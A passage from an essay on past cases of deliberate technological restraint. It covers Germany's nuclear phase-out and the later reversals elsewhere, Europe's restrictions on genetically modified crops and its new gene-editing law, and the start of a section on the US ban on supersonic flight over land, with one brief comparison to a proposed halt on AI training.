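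The researchers collected hourly data on electricity demand, weather, fuel prices and power plants' output and running costs. They subtracted wind and solar production from demand to get the amount that other plants had to supply. Then they trained a machine-learning model to predict how much each plant would produce in given conditions, and made two predictions for every hour, one with the reactor closures and one without. The difference between the two shows which plants replaced the lost nuclear output. The replacement plants can change from hour to hour, since an extra reactor displaces different plants on a windy night than on a cold, still evening.

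Coal plants and imports replaced most of the electricity lost when Germany closed its reactors. New wind and solar power would have reduced coal output, but the closures kept it level. Germany would also have exported even more electricity with its reactors running.

The peer-reviewed version, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis et al., 2022), estimates a social cost of €3 to €8 billion a year, or roughly 0.1 to 0.25% of German output, mostly from deaths caused by local air pollution. It concludes that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the closures worthwhile.

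The working paper of 2020 had put the cost higher, at $12 billion a year, with more than 70% of it from deaths. AI Impacts itemises the costs from the working paper:

| Yearly effect of the closures, working-paper figures | Amount |
|---|---|
| Added cost of running power plants | $1.6 billion |
| Climate damage | $1.8 billion |
| Early deaths from air pollution | 1,100 |
| Benefit from less waste and accident risk | $0.2 billion |

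The published total is lower, so the table is only a rough guide to the proportions. It does show that the total depends heavily on the value assigned to a life. If the first two items come to $3.4 billion, the deaths must account for about $8.6 billion, or nearly $8 million each. At $3 million each, the total would fall to $6.7 billion.

The safety benefit of closing the reactors looks tiny because severe accidents are rare. If one cost €300 billion, well above the Japanese government's estimate for Fukushima, closing ten reactors would have to prevent one every century to justify a cost of even €3 billion a year. That would require each reactor to have had a one-in-a-thousand chance of such an accident every year. The world's reactors have had two accidents on that scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 20,000 reactor-years, or one per 10,000. German reactors would have had to be about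 ten times as dangerous as the average.

Defenders of the phase-out can object that an average loss treats a thousand scattered deaths a year as equivalent to an occasional disaster that empties a city, and a densely populated country might reasonably fear the disaster more. *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2020) describes a similar pattern in transport, where plane and train accidents cause more emotion than the 3,000 or more deaths on French roads each year. This explains why voters might accept the losses, but not whether they were right to. Jarvis and his co-authors suspect that many people did not know how much harm air pollution does.

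Another defence of the phase-out concerns the *Energiewende*, Germany's programme to replace fossil fuels with renewable energy. *Dear Dr. Dollar*, an economics column in *Dollars & Sense* written before the last closures, concedes that an old reactor is cheap to run, since customers have already paid for its construction and its owners will have to dismantle it anyway. It still denies that early closure was an expensive mistake, because Germany had committed itself to the Energiewende. This would be a strong reply if the phase-out led Germany to build more wind and solar power than it otherwise would have. Jarvis and his co-authors take renewable output as given, so their method cannot detect such an effect. But if Germany would have built the same wind and solar power anyway, the reactors could have replaced coal in the meantime.

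Their data also end in 2017, so they leave out the seven later closures and the 2022 energy crisis, when electricity was several times more expensive and each lost reactor presumably cost far more.

The preprint *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* covers all seventeen reactors, uses hourly generation data, and finds that the closures caused avoidable carbon emissions. WePlanet, a campaign group that favours nuclear power, estimates in *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026) that the phase-out had caused 950 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions and 24,000 early deaths by March 2026. That is about 1,600 deaths a year since 2011, compared with 1,100 a year in the working paper, which covered only ten of the closures.

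The utilities could have collected only part of the gain from keeping their reactors open. Jarvis and colleagues assume that a German reactor costs about $10 per megawatt-hour to run, and electricity sold for about $42 in 2017. A 1.3-gigawatt reactor running 90% of the time would have earned about $325 million a year before fixed costs. That gave the utilities reason to sue, and they did. But, like American utilities, they could not charge for preventing deaths, which was most of the benefit Germany gave up.

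### Italy's two votes, and France

Italians voted on nuclear power in November 1987, a year and a half after Chernobyl. The three questions concerned technical matters, such as payments to towns that hosted reactors, rather than whether to close the plants. The anti-nuclear side won each with 70 to 80% of the vote. Politicians took the results as a rejection of nuclear power, and by 1990 all four Italian plants had shut.

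In 2008 a new Italian government called the phase-out a terrible mistake that had cost the country over €50 billion, or about €2.4 billion for each year since the 1987 referendum. That figure is hardly neutral, since it came from ministers who wanted reactors. They planned new plants, but opponents forced another referendum in June 2011, three months after Fukushima, and 94% of voters rejected the plan. Both votes came soon after a foreign accident, so they are poor evidence of what Italians would have chosen without one. Italy could also replace some of the lost power with imported electricity, much of it from France and Switzerland, where reactors supply a large share, so it continued to use some nuclear power after giving up its own reactors.

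France made the opposite decision after the oil crisis of 1973. In 1974 Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced a programme to generate most of the country's electricity from nuclear power, without public or parliamentary debate. Many people protested in France too, but with far less success than in Germany, and reactors came to supply about 70% of French electricity. France had little oil, gas or cheap coal of its own, and a state-owned utility built the reactors, so opponents had few opportunities to intervene. In 2022, however, corrosion and postponed maintenance shut about half of the reactors, and France had to import electricity from Germany. Defenders of the German exit often cite this.

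### Japan's shutdown

Before 2011 Japan had 54 reactors that supplied more than a quarter of its electricity. Each had to stop for inspection about once every 13 months, and after the Fukushima accident officials did not let the stopped reactors start again. By May 2012 none was running. A centre-left government proposed to abandon nuclear power by the end of the 2030s, but it lost the election that December, and the new prime minister, Shinzo Abe, dropped the plan.

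Japan's government wanted its reactors back, but restarting even a few took years. A new regulator introduced stricter standards in 2013 and had to approve each plant. By custom, local authorities also had to consent, and residents sometimes won court orders against a restart. The shutdown had begun as a deliberate precaution, but it continued largely because of these obstacles. Apart from two reactors that ran for about a year, none restarted until 2015, and 14 had restarted by the end of 2025.

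In *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) found that when Japan shut down its nuclear plants, utilities switched to fossil fuels and electricity prices rose. People responded by using less energy, and more of them died in very cold weather. Higher prices could plausibly have led to these deaths, since many Japanese households heat their rooms with electricity.

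The research brief *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* compares the deaths from higher electricity prices with those from the Fukushima accident. An estimated 1,232 people died because of the evacuation, and radiation is projected to eventually kill another 130. If the estimates of deaths from higher prices hold for the whole country, those deaths probably exceeded the accident's total within four years, which would mean at least 340 a year.

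Most of the deaths attributed to the accident in this comparison also came from a precaution, since the evacuation killed far more people than radiation is expected to. Neidell and colleagues are in effect comparing the deaths from two responses to the accident, evacuating people and shutting down reactors. For the shutdown, they count only deaths caused by higher electricity prices, so deaths from the extra air pollution would add to the total.

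It was reasonable for Japan to stop its reactors until independent inspectors had checked them. In 2011 nobody knew whether other plants had faults similar to Fukushima's, and a parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2012 that the regulators had been too close to the industry they supervised. The government could have protected poor households from the price rise by subsidising their heating. This is a good case for the first few years of the shutdown, but a weaker one for a wait of more than a decade.

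### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

Several governments have since turned back towards nuclear power. By October 2026, 15 of the EU's 27 members belonged to an alliance that promotes it, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgium chairs European Nuclear Alliance* (2026). The actual changes are more modest than this suggests:

| Country | Decision to stop | Latest change | Reactors in service |
|---|---|---|---|
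| Belgium | Law of 2003 | Government dropped the phase-out in 2025 | 2 |
| Taiwan | Government policy from 2016 | Voters rejected the policy in November 2026 | 0 |
| Italy | Votes of 1987 and 2011 | Parliament passed an enabling law in September 2026 | 0 |
| Switzerland | Ban on new plants, approved in 2017 | Upper house voted to lift the ban in March 2026 | 4 |
| Japan | Shutdown after 2011, no ban | Restarts since 2015 | About 15 |
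| Germany | Laws of 2002 and 2011 | None | 0 |

Belgium has gone furthest in law. In April 2026 the prime minister, Bart De Wever, announced that the state wanted to buy all seven Belgian reactors from the French company Engie, including the staff and the liability for waste. According to the Slovenian news report *Belgija obrača smer*, a deal would halt the dismantling of the five closed reactors, and high energy prices after the war in Ukraine and tension in the Middle East led to the change. The negotiators missed target dates in October and November and set a new one of 12 December, but they still disagreed about the price (nuclear-news, *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended*, 2026).

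Taiwan closed its last working reactor in May 2025. That August voters supported restarting it by almost three to one, but turnout was too low for the result to count. The opposition Nationalist Party tried again with a referendum alongside the local elections of 28 November 2026, and a majority voted to scrap the "nuclear-free homeland" policy. According to an Associated Press report reproduced by nuclear-news, *Taiwan votes to end ‘nuclear-free homeland’ policy* (2026), the plant is being refurbished and could restart in two years. Taiwan had no legal ban to repeal, so the government has to act on the result.

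On 23 September 2026, the Italian Senate gave final approval, by 81 votes to 51, to a law reversing the country's prohibition on nuclear power. nuclear-news' *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy* (2026) reports that the government has 12 months to write decrees on licensing, safety, waste and sites, and that any construction is years away.

Switzerland never ordered its existing reactors to close by a fixed date. *Olaszország visszatér az atomenergiához, Svájc üzemidőt hosszabbít* (2026), an article in the Hungarian newspaper Magyar Nemzet, describes a Swiss government study which found that two of the plants could run for 80 years instead of 60, for an extra 0.7 to 1.2 billion francs each. The upper house has voted to allow new plants, but the lower house must also agree before the law can change, and opponents can then force a popular vote.

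Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant, is the symbolic case in Japan. It belongs to Tepco, the company that ran the Fukushima plant. The prefecture's governor approved a restart in November 2025, and Tepco started one of the seven reactors in January 2026, almost 15 years after the Fukushima accident. UNIAN's *Бельгія повертається до "мирного атому"*, a Ukrainian report mainly about Belgium, mentions the governor's approval as part of a wider return to nuclear power.

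### Why Germany did not turn back

Expensive imported fuel gave all these governments a reason to reconsider their phase-outs, but it doesn't explain why only some did. Germany depended on Russian gas more than most of its neighbours and still closed its last reactors during the energy crisis. Fatih Birol, head of the International Energy Agency, has called the exit a historic mistake. Friedrich Merz, the conservative chancellor since 2025, has also called it a mistake, but his government has not tried to reverse it.

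The condition of the reactors matters more to whether a country can reverse a phase-out. Japan kept most of its newer plants intact, Switzerland kept its plants running, and Belgium and Taiwan changed course before they had finished dismantling theirs. German owners began dismantling soon after closure and say they have no interest in restarting. In October 2025 they blew up the cooling towers at Gundremmingen in Bavaria. WePlanet's *Graveyard silence or calm before the storm?* asks when the public outcry will come. A halt to AI like the one MIRI proposes would be closer to the Japanese case, because the chips would stay in working order in monitored facilities. A government that changed its mind could resume training within weeks or months, whereas a new reactor takes a decade.

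Italy is the exception, as it changed its law despite having no reactors left to restart. Politics explains the difference better than engineering does. Giorgia Meloni's coalition wanted reactors and had the votes, while Merz governs with the Social Democrats, whose party wrote the 2002 law. Taiwanese voters could bypass a reluctant government through a referendum, an option German voters don't have for federal laws. A future German coalition without the Social Democrats or the Greens could repeal the ban in a few months, but would still need to find a company willing to build reactors.

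## Genetically modified crops in Europe

Most European countries rejected genetically modified crops before many of their farmers had tried them, whereas Germany closed nuclear reactors it had already paid for.

Breeders have always changed the genes of crops by choosing which plants to cross. To make a genetically modified crop, scientists alter a plant's DNA directly, usually by inserting a gene from another species. They put the gene into plant cells, often using a soil bacterium that naturally transfers DNA into plants. They then grow whole plants from the cells that took it up and cross the best ones into commercial varieties.

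Two traits account for nearly all the modified crops that farmers grow. Insect-resistant crops carry a gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) and make a protein that kills certain caterpillars and beetles when they eat the plant. Herbicide-tolerant crops survive a weedkiller, usually glyphosate, so a farmer can spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. Many varieties now have both traits.

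Farmers worldwide planted about 210 million hectares of genetically modified crops in 2024, more than all the farmland in the EU. EU farmers plant well under 100,000 hectares a year, nearly all of it in Spain. The only such crop they grow is MON 810, an insect-resistant maize that the EU approved in 1998.

### Beef, soy and the moratorium

In March 1996, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, the British government conceded that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. That autumn, the first shipments of soybeans that Monsanto had modified to tolerate the herbicide glyphosate arrived from the United States. American traders had mixed them with ordinary soybeans, so European food companies could not tell which of their products contained the modified ones.

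Shoppers had not been hostile at first. Earlier in 1996, British supermarkets had begun selling a purée made from genetically modified tomatoes. It was clearly labelled, cost less than ordinary purée, and sold well.

Public opinion turned against modified crops in 1998 and 1999. Arpad Pusztai, a biochemist at a Scottish research institute, said on television that rats he had fed on modified potatoes grew less well and had weaker immune systems. His institute suspended him, and a Royal Society review found the experiment too flawed to support any conclusion. Newspapers wrote about "Frankenstein food", and supermarkets promised to remove modified ingredients from their own-brand products. Activists tore up trial plots in Britain and France, and an English jury acquitted 28 Greenpeace campaigners who had done so. No modified crop had harmed anyone, but the earlier scare over mad cow disease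 had damaged trust in the officials who vouched for the safety of food.

In June 1999 ministers from Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing genetically modified products. Together they had enough votes to do so. The EU had approved no new modified crop since October 1998, and it approved none until May 2004, after the new rules took effect. It never passed a law imposing this moratorium, which is why people call it informal.

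The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003 about the EU's moratorium on approving genetically modified crops. A WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the moratorium had caused "undue delay", in general and for 24 specific products. It also found that six governments had banned crops that the EU had already approved, without a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether the crops were safe and did not object to the EU having an approval procedure. The moratorium had already ended, so the ruling changed little. Canada and Argentina later settled, and the United States never introduced the retaliatory tariffs it had asked to impose.

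### Where an application stalls

Directive 2001/18, the law that has governed the release of modified organisms since 2001, sets out these steps for a company that wants farmers to grow its crop:

1. The company sends one national authority a file describing the inserted DNA, the field trials, the environmental risks and a plan for monitoring.
2. The authority has 90 days to write an assessment.
3. The other governments and the European Commission, the EU's executive, have 60 days to comment or object.
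4. If nobody objects, the authority gives its consent for up to ten years.
5. If somebody maintains an objection, the Commission consults the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), drafts a decision and puts it to a committee of member governments.

In practice, somebody always objects to a food crop. Since 2004 companies have mostly used a second procedure, for crops that people or animals will eat, under which the application goes to the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) early on. EFSA has six months to give its opinion, but the clock stops whenever it asks for more data, which adds years.

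Applications then stall in the committee. A draft passes or fails only if at least 55% of governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, vote the same way. Germany has nearly 19% of the population and France about 15%. If both abstain, nearly all the others have to agree, because together they represent only about 66%. Usually neither the committee nor the appeal produces a decision, and the choice goes back to the Commission. The Commission then approves imports for food and feed, but it has been unwilling to approve crops for growing against the wishes of so many governments.

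Pioneer, an American seed company, applied in 2001 to sell an insect-resistant maize called 1507 to European farmers. EFSA gave a favourable opinion in 2005, but the Commission delayed, and in 2013 an EU court ruled that it had unlawfully failed to act. The next year 19 of the 28 governments opposed the maize and five supported it, but under the weighted voting of the time this was not enough to reject it. The Commission could have approved the maize but never did. BASF waited from 1996 to 2010 for approval of a potato that makes starch for industry, and gave up selling it in Europe two years later. These delays came mostly from friction in the approval process, rather than from a decision by identifiable ministers like the 1999 declaration.

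A 2015 law let each government ban the growing of a modified crop for reasons other than safety, such as land use or farm policy. The Commission had hoped to end the deadlock this way, because governments that could refuse a crop at home might stop blocking it for others. Seventeen countries and four regions promptly opted out, but no new approvals for growing followed in the next ten years.

*Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation* (2026), published by GMWatch, a British site that campaigns against modified crops, attributes the near-absence of these crops to opposition from consumers and the market. In 1999, supermarkets dropped modified ingredients that they could legally sell, which supports this explanation. But consumer opposition can't be the whole explanation. French farmers grew about 22,000 hectares of MON 810 in 2007 and stopped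 because their government banned it. Spanish farmers have at times planted it on about a third of the country's maize land, mostly for animal feed, so shoppers don't see it on a label.

### The soy that Europe imports

European farmers will not or cannot plant modified soy, but they feed it to their animals. Soymeal, which is what is left of the beans once the oil is removed, is nearly half protein and suits pigs and poultry. In the marketing year that ended in June 2025, the EU imported roughly 14 million tonnes of soybeans and 19 million tonnes of soymeal, mainly from Brazil, Argentina and the United States, where well over 90% of soy is modified. The EU grows about 3 million tonnes of soybeans.

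Crushing a tonne of beans leaves about 0.8 tonnes of meal, so these imports correspond to nearly 38 million tonnes of beans. At a typical European yield of three tonnes per hectare, growing that much in Europe would take more than 12 million hectares, about the area of Italy's farmland. Farmers could not replace the imports without giving up other crops, and would struggle to find enough unmodified soy elsewhere.

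The labelling rules hide the imports from shoppers. A shop must label food made from modified maize, but not bacon from a pig that ate modified soy. Governments relaxed the restrictions when they threatened the feed supply. In 2009 inspectors turned away American soy cargoes that contained traces of unapproved maize, and livestock farmers protested about the cost. In 2011 the EU began to tolerate traces of up to 0.1% in feed. Europe has therefore avoided restrictions that would have been expensive, much as Italy gave up nuclear reactors but kept buying French electricity.

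### What farmers gain

Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim (2014), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops*, combined 147 studies of modified soy, maize and cotton. Each study compared modified with conventional crops, using either farm surveys or field trials. On average the modified crops yielded 22% more, needed 37% less pesticide and earned farmers 68% more profit. The two traits had quite different effects:

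| Average effect | Insect-resistant crops | Herbicide-tolerant crops |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | +25% | +9% |
| Quantity of pesticide | −42% | no significant change |
| Farmers' profit | +69% | +64% |

Yields rose about 14 percentage points more in developing countries than in rich ones. This makes sense because the Bt gene raises yields by preventing losses to insects, and farmers who could afford good insecticides were already losing less.

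Surveys can overstate the gains from modified seed, because the farmers who buy it first are often better farmers who would have had larger harvests anyway. Casper Worm Hansen and Asger Mose Wingender (2023) avoid part of this problem in *National and Global Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* by using the yields of whole countries. They measure how a crop's yield changed after a country gained access to modified seed, then subtract the change in the country's other crops to remove the effects of things like better roads or good weather. They also subtract the change in the same crop elsewhere to remove worldwide improvements in breeding. They still find higher yields, especially in poor countries. They estimate that without modified crops, the world would have needed 3.4% more cropland to produce what it did in 2019. They also calculate that national bans have limited the global gain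 to a third of its potential, and that poor countries would gain most from lifting the bans.

Europe has less to gain from modified crops. A survey of Spanish maize growers in the early 2000s found that Bt maize yielded about 12% more in the province of Zaragoza, where the European corn borer, a moth whose caterpillars tunnel through the stalks, does serious damage. It found no significant gain in two other provinces. Park, McFarlane and colleagues applied gains of this kind to the areas of maize, soy, cotton, rapeseed and sugar beet where European farmers would have reason to use modified seed, in *The impact of the EU regulatory constraint of transgenic crops on farm income* (2011). They estimated that farmers were forgoing €443 to €929 million a year. That is roughly €40 to €80 for each of the EU's approximately 12 million farms at the time, although growers of the five crops would have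 received nearly all of it.

The estimate covers only farmers' margins. *Genetically modified crops support climate change mitigation* (Kovak, Blaustein-Rejto and Qaim, 2022) estimates how much greenhouse gas emissions would fall if European farmers adopted modified crops as widely as American farmers have, assuming yield gains that researchers had measured elsewhere. Europe would produce more on the same land and import less, so farmers in other countries would clear less forest. The estimated saving is 33 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, or 7.5% of the EU's agricultural emissions, worth about $1.7 billion at the $51 a tonne that Heninger used for nuclear power. Most of the saving depends on the assumption that higher European harvests leave land elsewhere uncleared, which nobody can observe directly. Two of the three researchers worked for the Breakthrough Institute,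 which campaigns for modified crops as well as reactors.

These sums are small relative to the EU's economy, and few organisations could have collected them. Seed companies would have taken a share, but the largest were American. Europe's chemical companies sold the insecticides and weedkillers that modified seed often replaced, so they had less reason to fight for the crops. Shoppers would have noticed almost no benefit, since the traits helped farmers and the price of bread depends little on the price of grain.

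### What the critics dispute

Critics' best evidence against GM crops concerns herbicide use. Charles Benbrook (2012), in *Impacts of genetically engineered crops on pesticide use in the U.S.*, estimated that between 1996 and 2011 herbicide-tolerant crops added 239 million kilograms of herbicide to American fields, while Bt crops saved 56 million kilograms of insecticide. He had to assume how much herbicide farmers would otherwise have used. Perry, Ciliberto and colleagues (2016) used records from thousands of farms in *Genetically engineered crops and pesticide use in U.S. maize and soybeans*. They found that growers of herbicide-tolerant soy used 28% more herbicide than other soy growers, and that Bt maize growers used 11% less insecticide. These figures are by weight, and glyphosate is less toxic than many of the chemicals it replaced. When Perry and colleagues adjusted for toxicity, the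 difference in soy largely disappeared.

Much of the extra spraying is a response to resistance. When farmers use the same weedkiller on the same fields every year, the few weeds that survive it multiply. More than 50 weed species now include glyphosate-resistant plants, and Palmer amaranth, a pigweed that can grow taller than a person, has overrun cotton and soy fields in the American South. Companies responded with crops that also tolerate older weedkillers such as dicamba, which drifted onto neighbouring farms and damaged millions of acres of soy in 2017. Insects can also become resistant, as the pink bollworm, a cotton pest, did to Bt cotton in India. American growers combined Bt cotton with releases of sterile moths, and by 2018 they had eradicated the same insect from their fields. Resistance therefore depends partly on how farmers manage the crop, though critics can fairly answer that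 regulators have to plan for how farmers ordinarily manage it.

Another objection is that very few companies dominate the seed business. After mergers in 2017 and 2018, four firms sold more than half of the world's commercial seed. The US Department of Agriculture found that between 1990 and 2020, American seed prices rose by 463% for crops grown mostly from modified seed, while the prices farmers received for their crops rose by 56%. Because modified seed is patented, farmers also may not save it for the next year. Most American farmers still choose it, so they presumably earn more with it, but the companies keep much of the gain.

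The yield evidence is also weaker than the 22% suggests. *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a review by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, found no sign that American yields had risen faster since farmers adopted the crops. Maize yields in Western Europe have grown about as fast as American ones, with almost no modified seed. The review accepted that Bt crops had reduced losses where insects were a serious problem, and found no evidence that modified food was more dangerous to eat than other food. Good substitutes would explain these results. European farmers may have lost little by doing without the Bt gene because they could buy well-bred conventional seed and effective pesticides, while farmers in poorer countries often had neither.

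### Golden Rice

Many of those countries took account of European opinion or faced campaigns by the same organisations. The best-known crop affected is golden rice. Ordinary white rice contains no beta-carotene, the orange pigment that the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of the vitamin blinds an estimated 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and about half of them die within a year of losing their sight. In 2000 Ingo Potrykus in Zurich and Peter Beyer in Freiburg announced that they had inserted genes from a daffodil and a bacterium to make the grain produce beta-carotene. The first version contained too little to help much. In 2005 Syngenta replaced the daffodil gene with one from maize, and the new rice contained up to 23 times as much. The developers agreed to let poor farmers use the rice without paying royalties.

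No farmer could legally grow Golden Rice commercially until 2021. In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (2014), Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman tried to value the delay. They treated approval as a decision that a government can postpone but not easily reverse, so a government may reasonably wait if it fears costs it cannot yet estimate. They calculated that India's delay was justified only if those feared costs were at least $199 million a year for about a decade. They also estimated that the delay led to the loss of 1.4 million years of life in India alone.

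The 1.4 million often quoted as the toll of the campaign against Golden Rice assumes that the rice was ready to plant soon after 2000. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover, who studied the project in the Philippines, attribute the delay to problems with the plants. Breeders at the International Rice Research Institute near Manila had trouble moving the trait into local varieties without losing yield, and they had to start again with another line after their leading candidate performed badly in field trials. Activists destroyed a trial plot in 2013, but it was one of several. Potrykus blames regulation for much of the lost time, since the rules slowed outdoor trials and led developers to commit early to a single line instead of testing many. Nobody has separated the two causes, so only some unknown part of the 1.4 million is due to the restriction.

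The benefit is also uncertain. An earlier study by Stein, Sachdev and Qaim estimated that Golden Rice could remove 9 to 59% of India's burden of disease from vitamin A deficiency, depending on how many people ate it and how much of the pigment survived storage and cooking. Vitamin A capsules are a substitute that costs a few cents each, and children need only two a year. In the Philippines, where Golden Rice was not in use, surveys found deficiency in about 40% of young children in 2003 and 15% in 2008. But farmers can replant the rice, whereas health workers must reach every child with capsules every six months.

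In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve Golden Rice for commercial growing. Farmers had harvested only small amounts when Greenpeace, the farmers' network MASIPAG and others went to court. On 17 April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permits for Golden Rice and a Bt aubergine and halted their planting until the government could show they were safe. The judges relied on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty about serious harm is no reason to delay protection. They considered the crops' safety unsettled, although food regulators in Australia, Canada and the United States had raised no safety objections to the rice. Government agencies and researchers contested the ruling.

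### Kenya and Zambia

In 2002, when drought left nearly three million Zambians short of food, the government refused American maize because some of it was genetically modified. Officials cited health, but also feared that farmers would plant the grain and European customers would then reject Zambian exports. A European rule that did Europeans little harm could therefore influence decisions in a country that had no comparable substitute for the maize.

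Kenya banned imports of modified food in November 2012, two months after the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini published a study in which rats that ate modified maize developed tumours. He had used a strain of rat that often develops tumours in old age, with only ten animals in each group, and the journal retracted the paper a year later. The ban remained until October 2022, when President William Ruto's new government lifted it during the worst drought in 40 years and allowed farmers to grow modified maize. Opponents sued. Kenyan courts upheld the change in 2023 and 2024, but in March 2025 the Court of Appeal suspended it pending a further appeal. The drought led the government to change its policy within weeks of an election, but the change did not result in farmers growing modified maize.

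Wesseler, Smart and colleagues (2017) estimated in *Foregone benefits of important food crop improvements in Sub-Saharan Africa* that between 440 and 4,000 fewer Kenyans would have died if the country had adopted insect-resistant maize in 2006. The range is wide because they had to estimate the yield gain, how quickly farmers would adopt the seed and how many deaths the extra food would prevent.

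### The Americas

American farmers began planting genetically modified crops on a large scale in 1996, the same year Argentina approved herbicide-tolerant soy. The US regulated these crops under existing laws on food, pests and pesticides, and by 2024 more than 90% of American soy, maize and cotton was genetically modified.

Brazil's courts blocked modified soy in 1998, around when Europe's moratorium began. Farmers in the south smuggled in seed from Argentina and saved part of each harvest for replanting. By 2003 so much of the crop was illegal that the government had to let them sell it, and a 2005 law opened the way for general approval. Brazil now grows more modified crops than any country except the United States. The ban was hard to enforce because farmers could profit from the seed at once and police could not tell modified soy from ordinary soy by sight. European governments never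 faced such widespread defiance, partly because their farmers grow little soy and receive large subsidies.

Governments and buyers have blocked some modified crops even in the Americas. Peru has had a moratorium since 2011, and Mexico, where maize originated, amended its constitution in 2025 to ban planting modified maize. Monsanto abandoned its glyphosate-tolerant wheat in 2004, after European and Japanese buyers warned that they would stop buying American wheat.

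### The new law on gene editing

Gene editing put pressure on the European rules because it can change a plant without adding foreign DNA. With CRISPR, developed in 2012, a breeder can cut a plant's DNA at a chosen place, and the cell often makes a small change as it repairs the cut. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) repeats a comparison by Jennifer Doudna, one of CRISPR's inventors, who likened it to a surgeon's scalpel and older methods to a "blacksmith's hammer."

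Since the mid-20th century, breeders had also used radiation and chemicals to cause random mutations, and Directive 2001/18 exempts the resulting plants. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption does not cover mutation methods developed mostly after the directive was adopted. A breeder who changed one letter of DNA with CRISPR therefore needed the full approval for a modified organism, while a breeder who changed thousands of letters with radiation did not. The Council, in which member governments meet, asked for a study, and in 2021 the Commission concluded that the law was unfit for some plants made with the newer methods. This was partly because no laboratory test can distinguish an edited plant from a natural mutant with the same DNA sequence, so inspectors cannot enforce the rule in such cases.

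The Commission proposed a new law in July 2023. Parliament passed it on 17 June 2026 by 431 votes to 201, with 29 abstentions, according to FoodIngredientsFirst's *NGT update* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) covers plants whose DNA breeders have edited at chosen places, or to which they have added DNA from the same species or a species that can cross with it, and divides these plants into two categories.

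A category 1 plant is one that could also have arisen in nature or through conventional breeding. A breeder may delete any amount of DNA, but may replace or insert no more than 20 letters at a time, unless the new stretch already exists in plants that could be crossed with the crop. Each stretch of DNA that codes for a protein may have at most three small edits or deletions, and each copy of the genome may have at most 20 changes in total. Maize, with two copies, may therefore carry 40 changes, and bread wheat, with six, may carry 120. EFSA has 30 working days to check a plant that a company wants to sell, and the Commission has another 30 to prepare a decision. A plant confirmed as category 1 is then exempt from the rules for modified organisms.

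| Plant | Rules from July 2028 |
|---|---|
| Edited within the category 1 limits | Same as ordinary varieties, after the check |
| Edited beyond those limits | Approval as a modified organism, with some adjustments |
| Edited to tolerate a herbicide or make a known insecticide | Approval as a modified organism, with some adjustments |
| Contains a gene from a species it cannot cross with | Existing approval rules, unchanged |

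The last two rows contain the traits that farmers in the Americas have used for 30 years. The regulation therefore recovers hardly any of the income that Park and colleagues calculated. According to its preamble, these traits are excluded because tolerant crops encourage weedkiller use and insecticides can harm pollinators, and the rules for plants with foreign genes do not need to change. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels, bans in organic production* lists low-gluten wheat, disease-resistant potatoes and drought-tolerant maize among the plants that could benefit, some of which are still in development. Governments can still forbid farmers to grow category 2 plants. Regnault-Roger and colleagues point out that the EU still has no equivalent route for edited farm animals or microbes.

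Even category 1 plants carry some restrictions. Seed bags must be labelled "NGT-1", and a public database will list the plants. Organic farmers may not use them, but can keep the organic label if their crops contain an unavoidable trace. Food in shops needs no label. Mondaq's *EU Regulation On Gene-edited Plants Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that companies can still patent edited plants. Organic growers and small breeders fear that patents will give large companies control of the seed supply, as critics of the older crops did. Parliament rejected amendments that would have limited seed patents, but the Commission must study the effects of patents and propose safeguards if it finds serious problems.

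The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 and applies from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission. The Commission still has to write the detailed rules on how breeders prove that a plant qualifies. Edited plants remain subject to the old law until the regulation applies.

Opponents have asked the EU's courts to annul the new GMO rules. On 2 September, Slovakia's government decided to sue. TASR's *Premiér* (2026), a Slovak news agency report, quotes Prime Minister Robert Fico as objecting that nobody knows what the plants could do to people. The case is now before the Court of Justice, according to GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* (2026). Eight companies and four farming associations filed another suit on 21 September. taz's *Genetisch veränderte Pflanzen* (2026), a German newspaper article, reports that their lawyer, Gerd Winter,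 argues that counting altered DNA letters is unscientific because a small change can have a large effect on a plant. He also expects pollen from edited plants to spread into organic and conventional crops, so that producers who promise food without genetic engineering could lose contracts or certificates.

Winter is right about small changes, but the same is true of natural mutations and of those that breeders cause with radiation, which the EU has never required anyone to test in this way. His point about pollen is harder to answer, because no test can identify an edit that looks like a natural mutation. The court must first decide whether the companies and associations are entitled to sue.

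## The ban on supersonic flight over land

In March 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States without special permission. The FAA had published a draft of the rule in 1970 and answered objections, so the ban fits the definition of deliberate restraint better than Europe's stalled crop approvals do. It is harder to establish what Americans lost. Supersonic airliners could still fly over the oceans, and Concorde, the only one to stay in service for long, did so for 27 years without earning back what Britain and France had spent developing it.

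### A boom along the whole route

Sound travels at about 760 miles per hour near the ground, but only about 660 in the cold air where airliners cruise. An aircraft's Mach number is its speed divided by the local speed of sound. Concorde cruised at Mach 2, or about 1,320 miles per hour.

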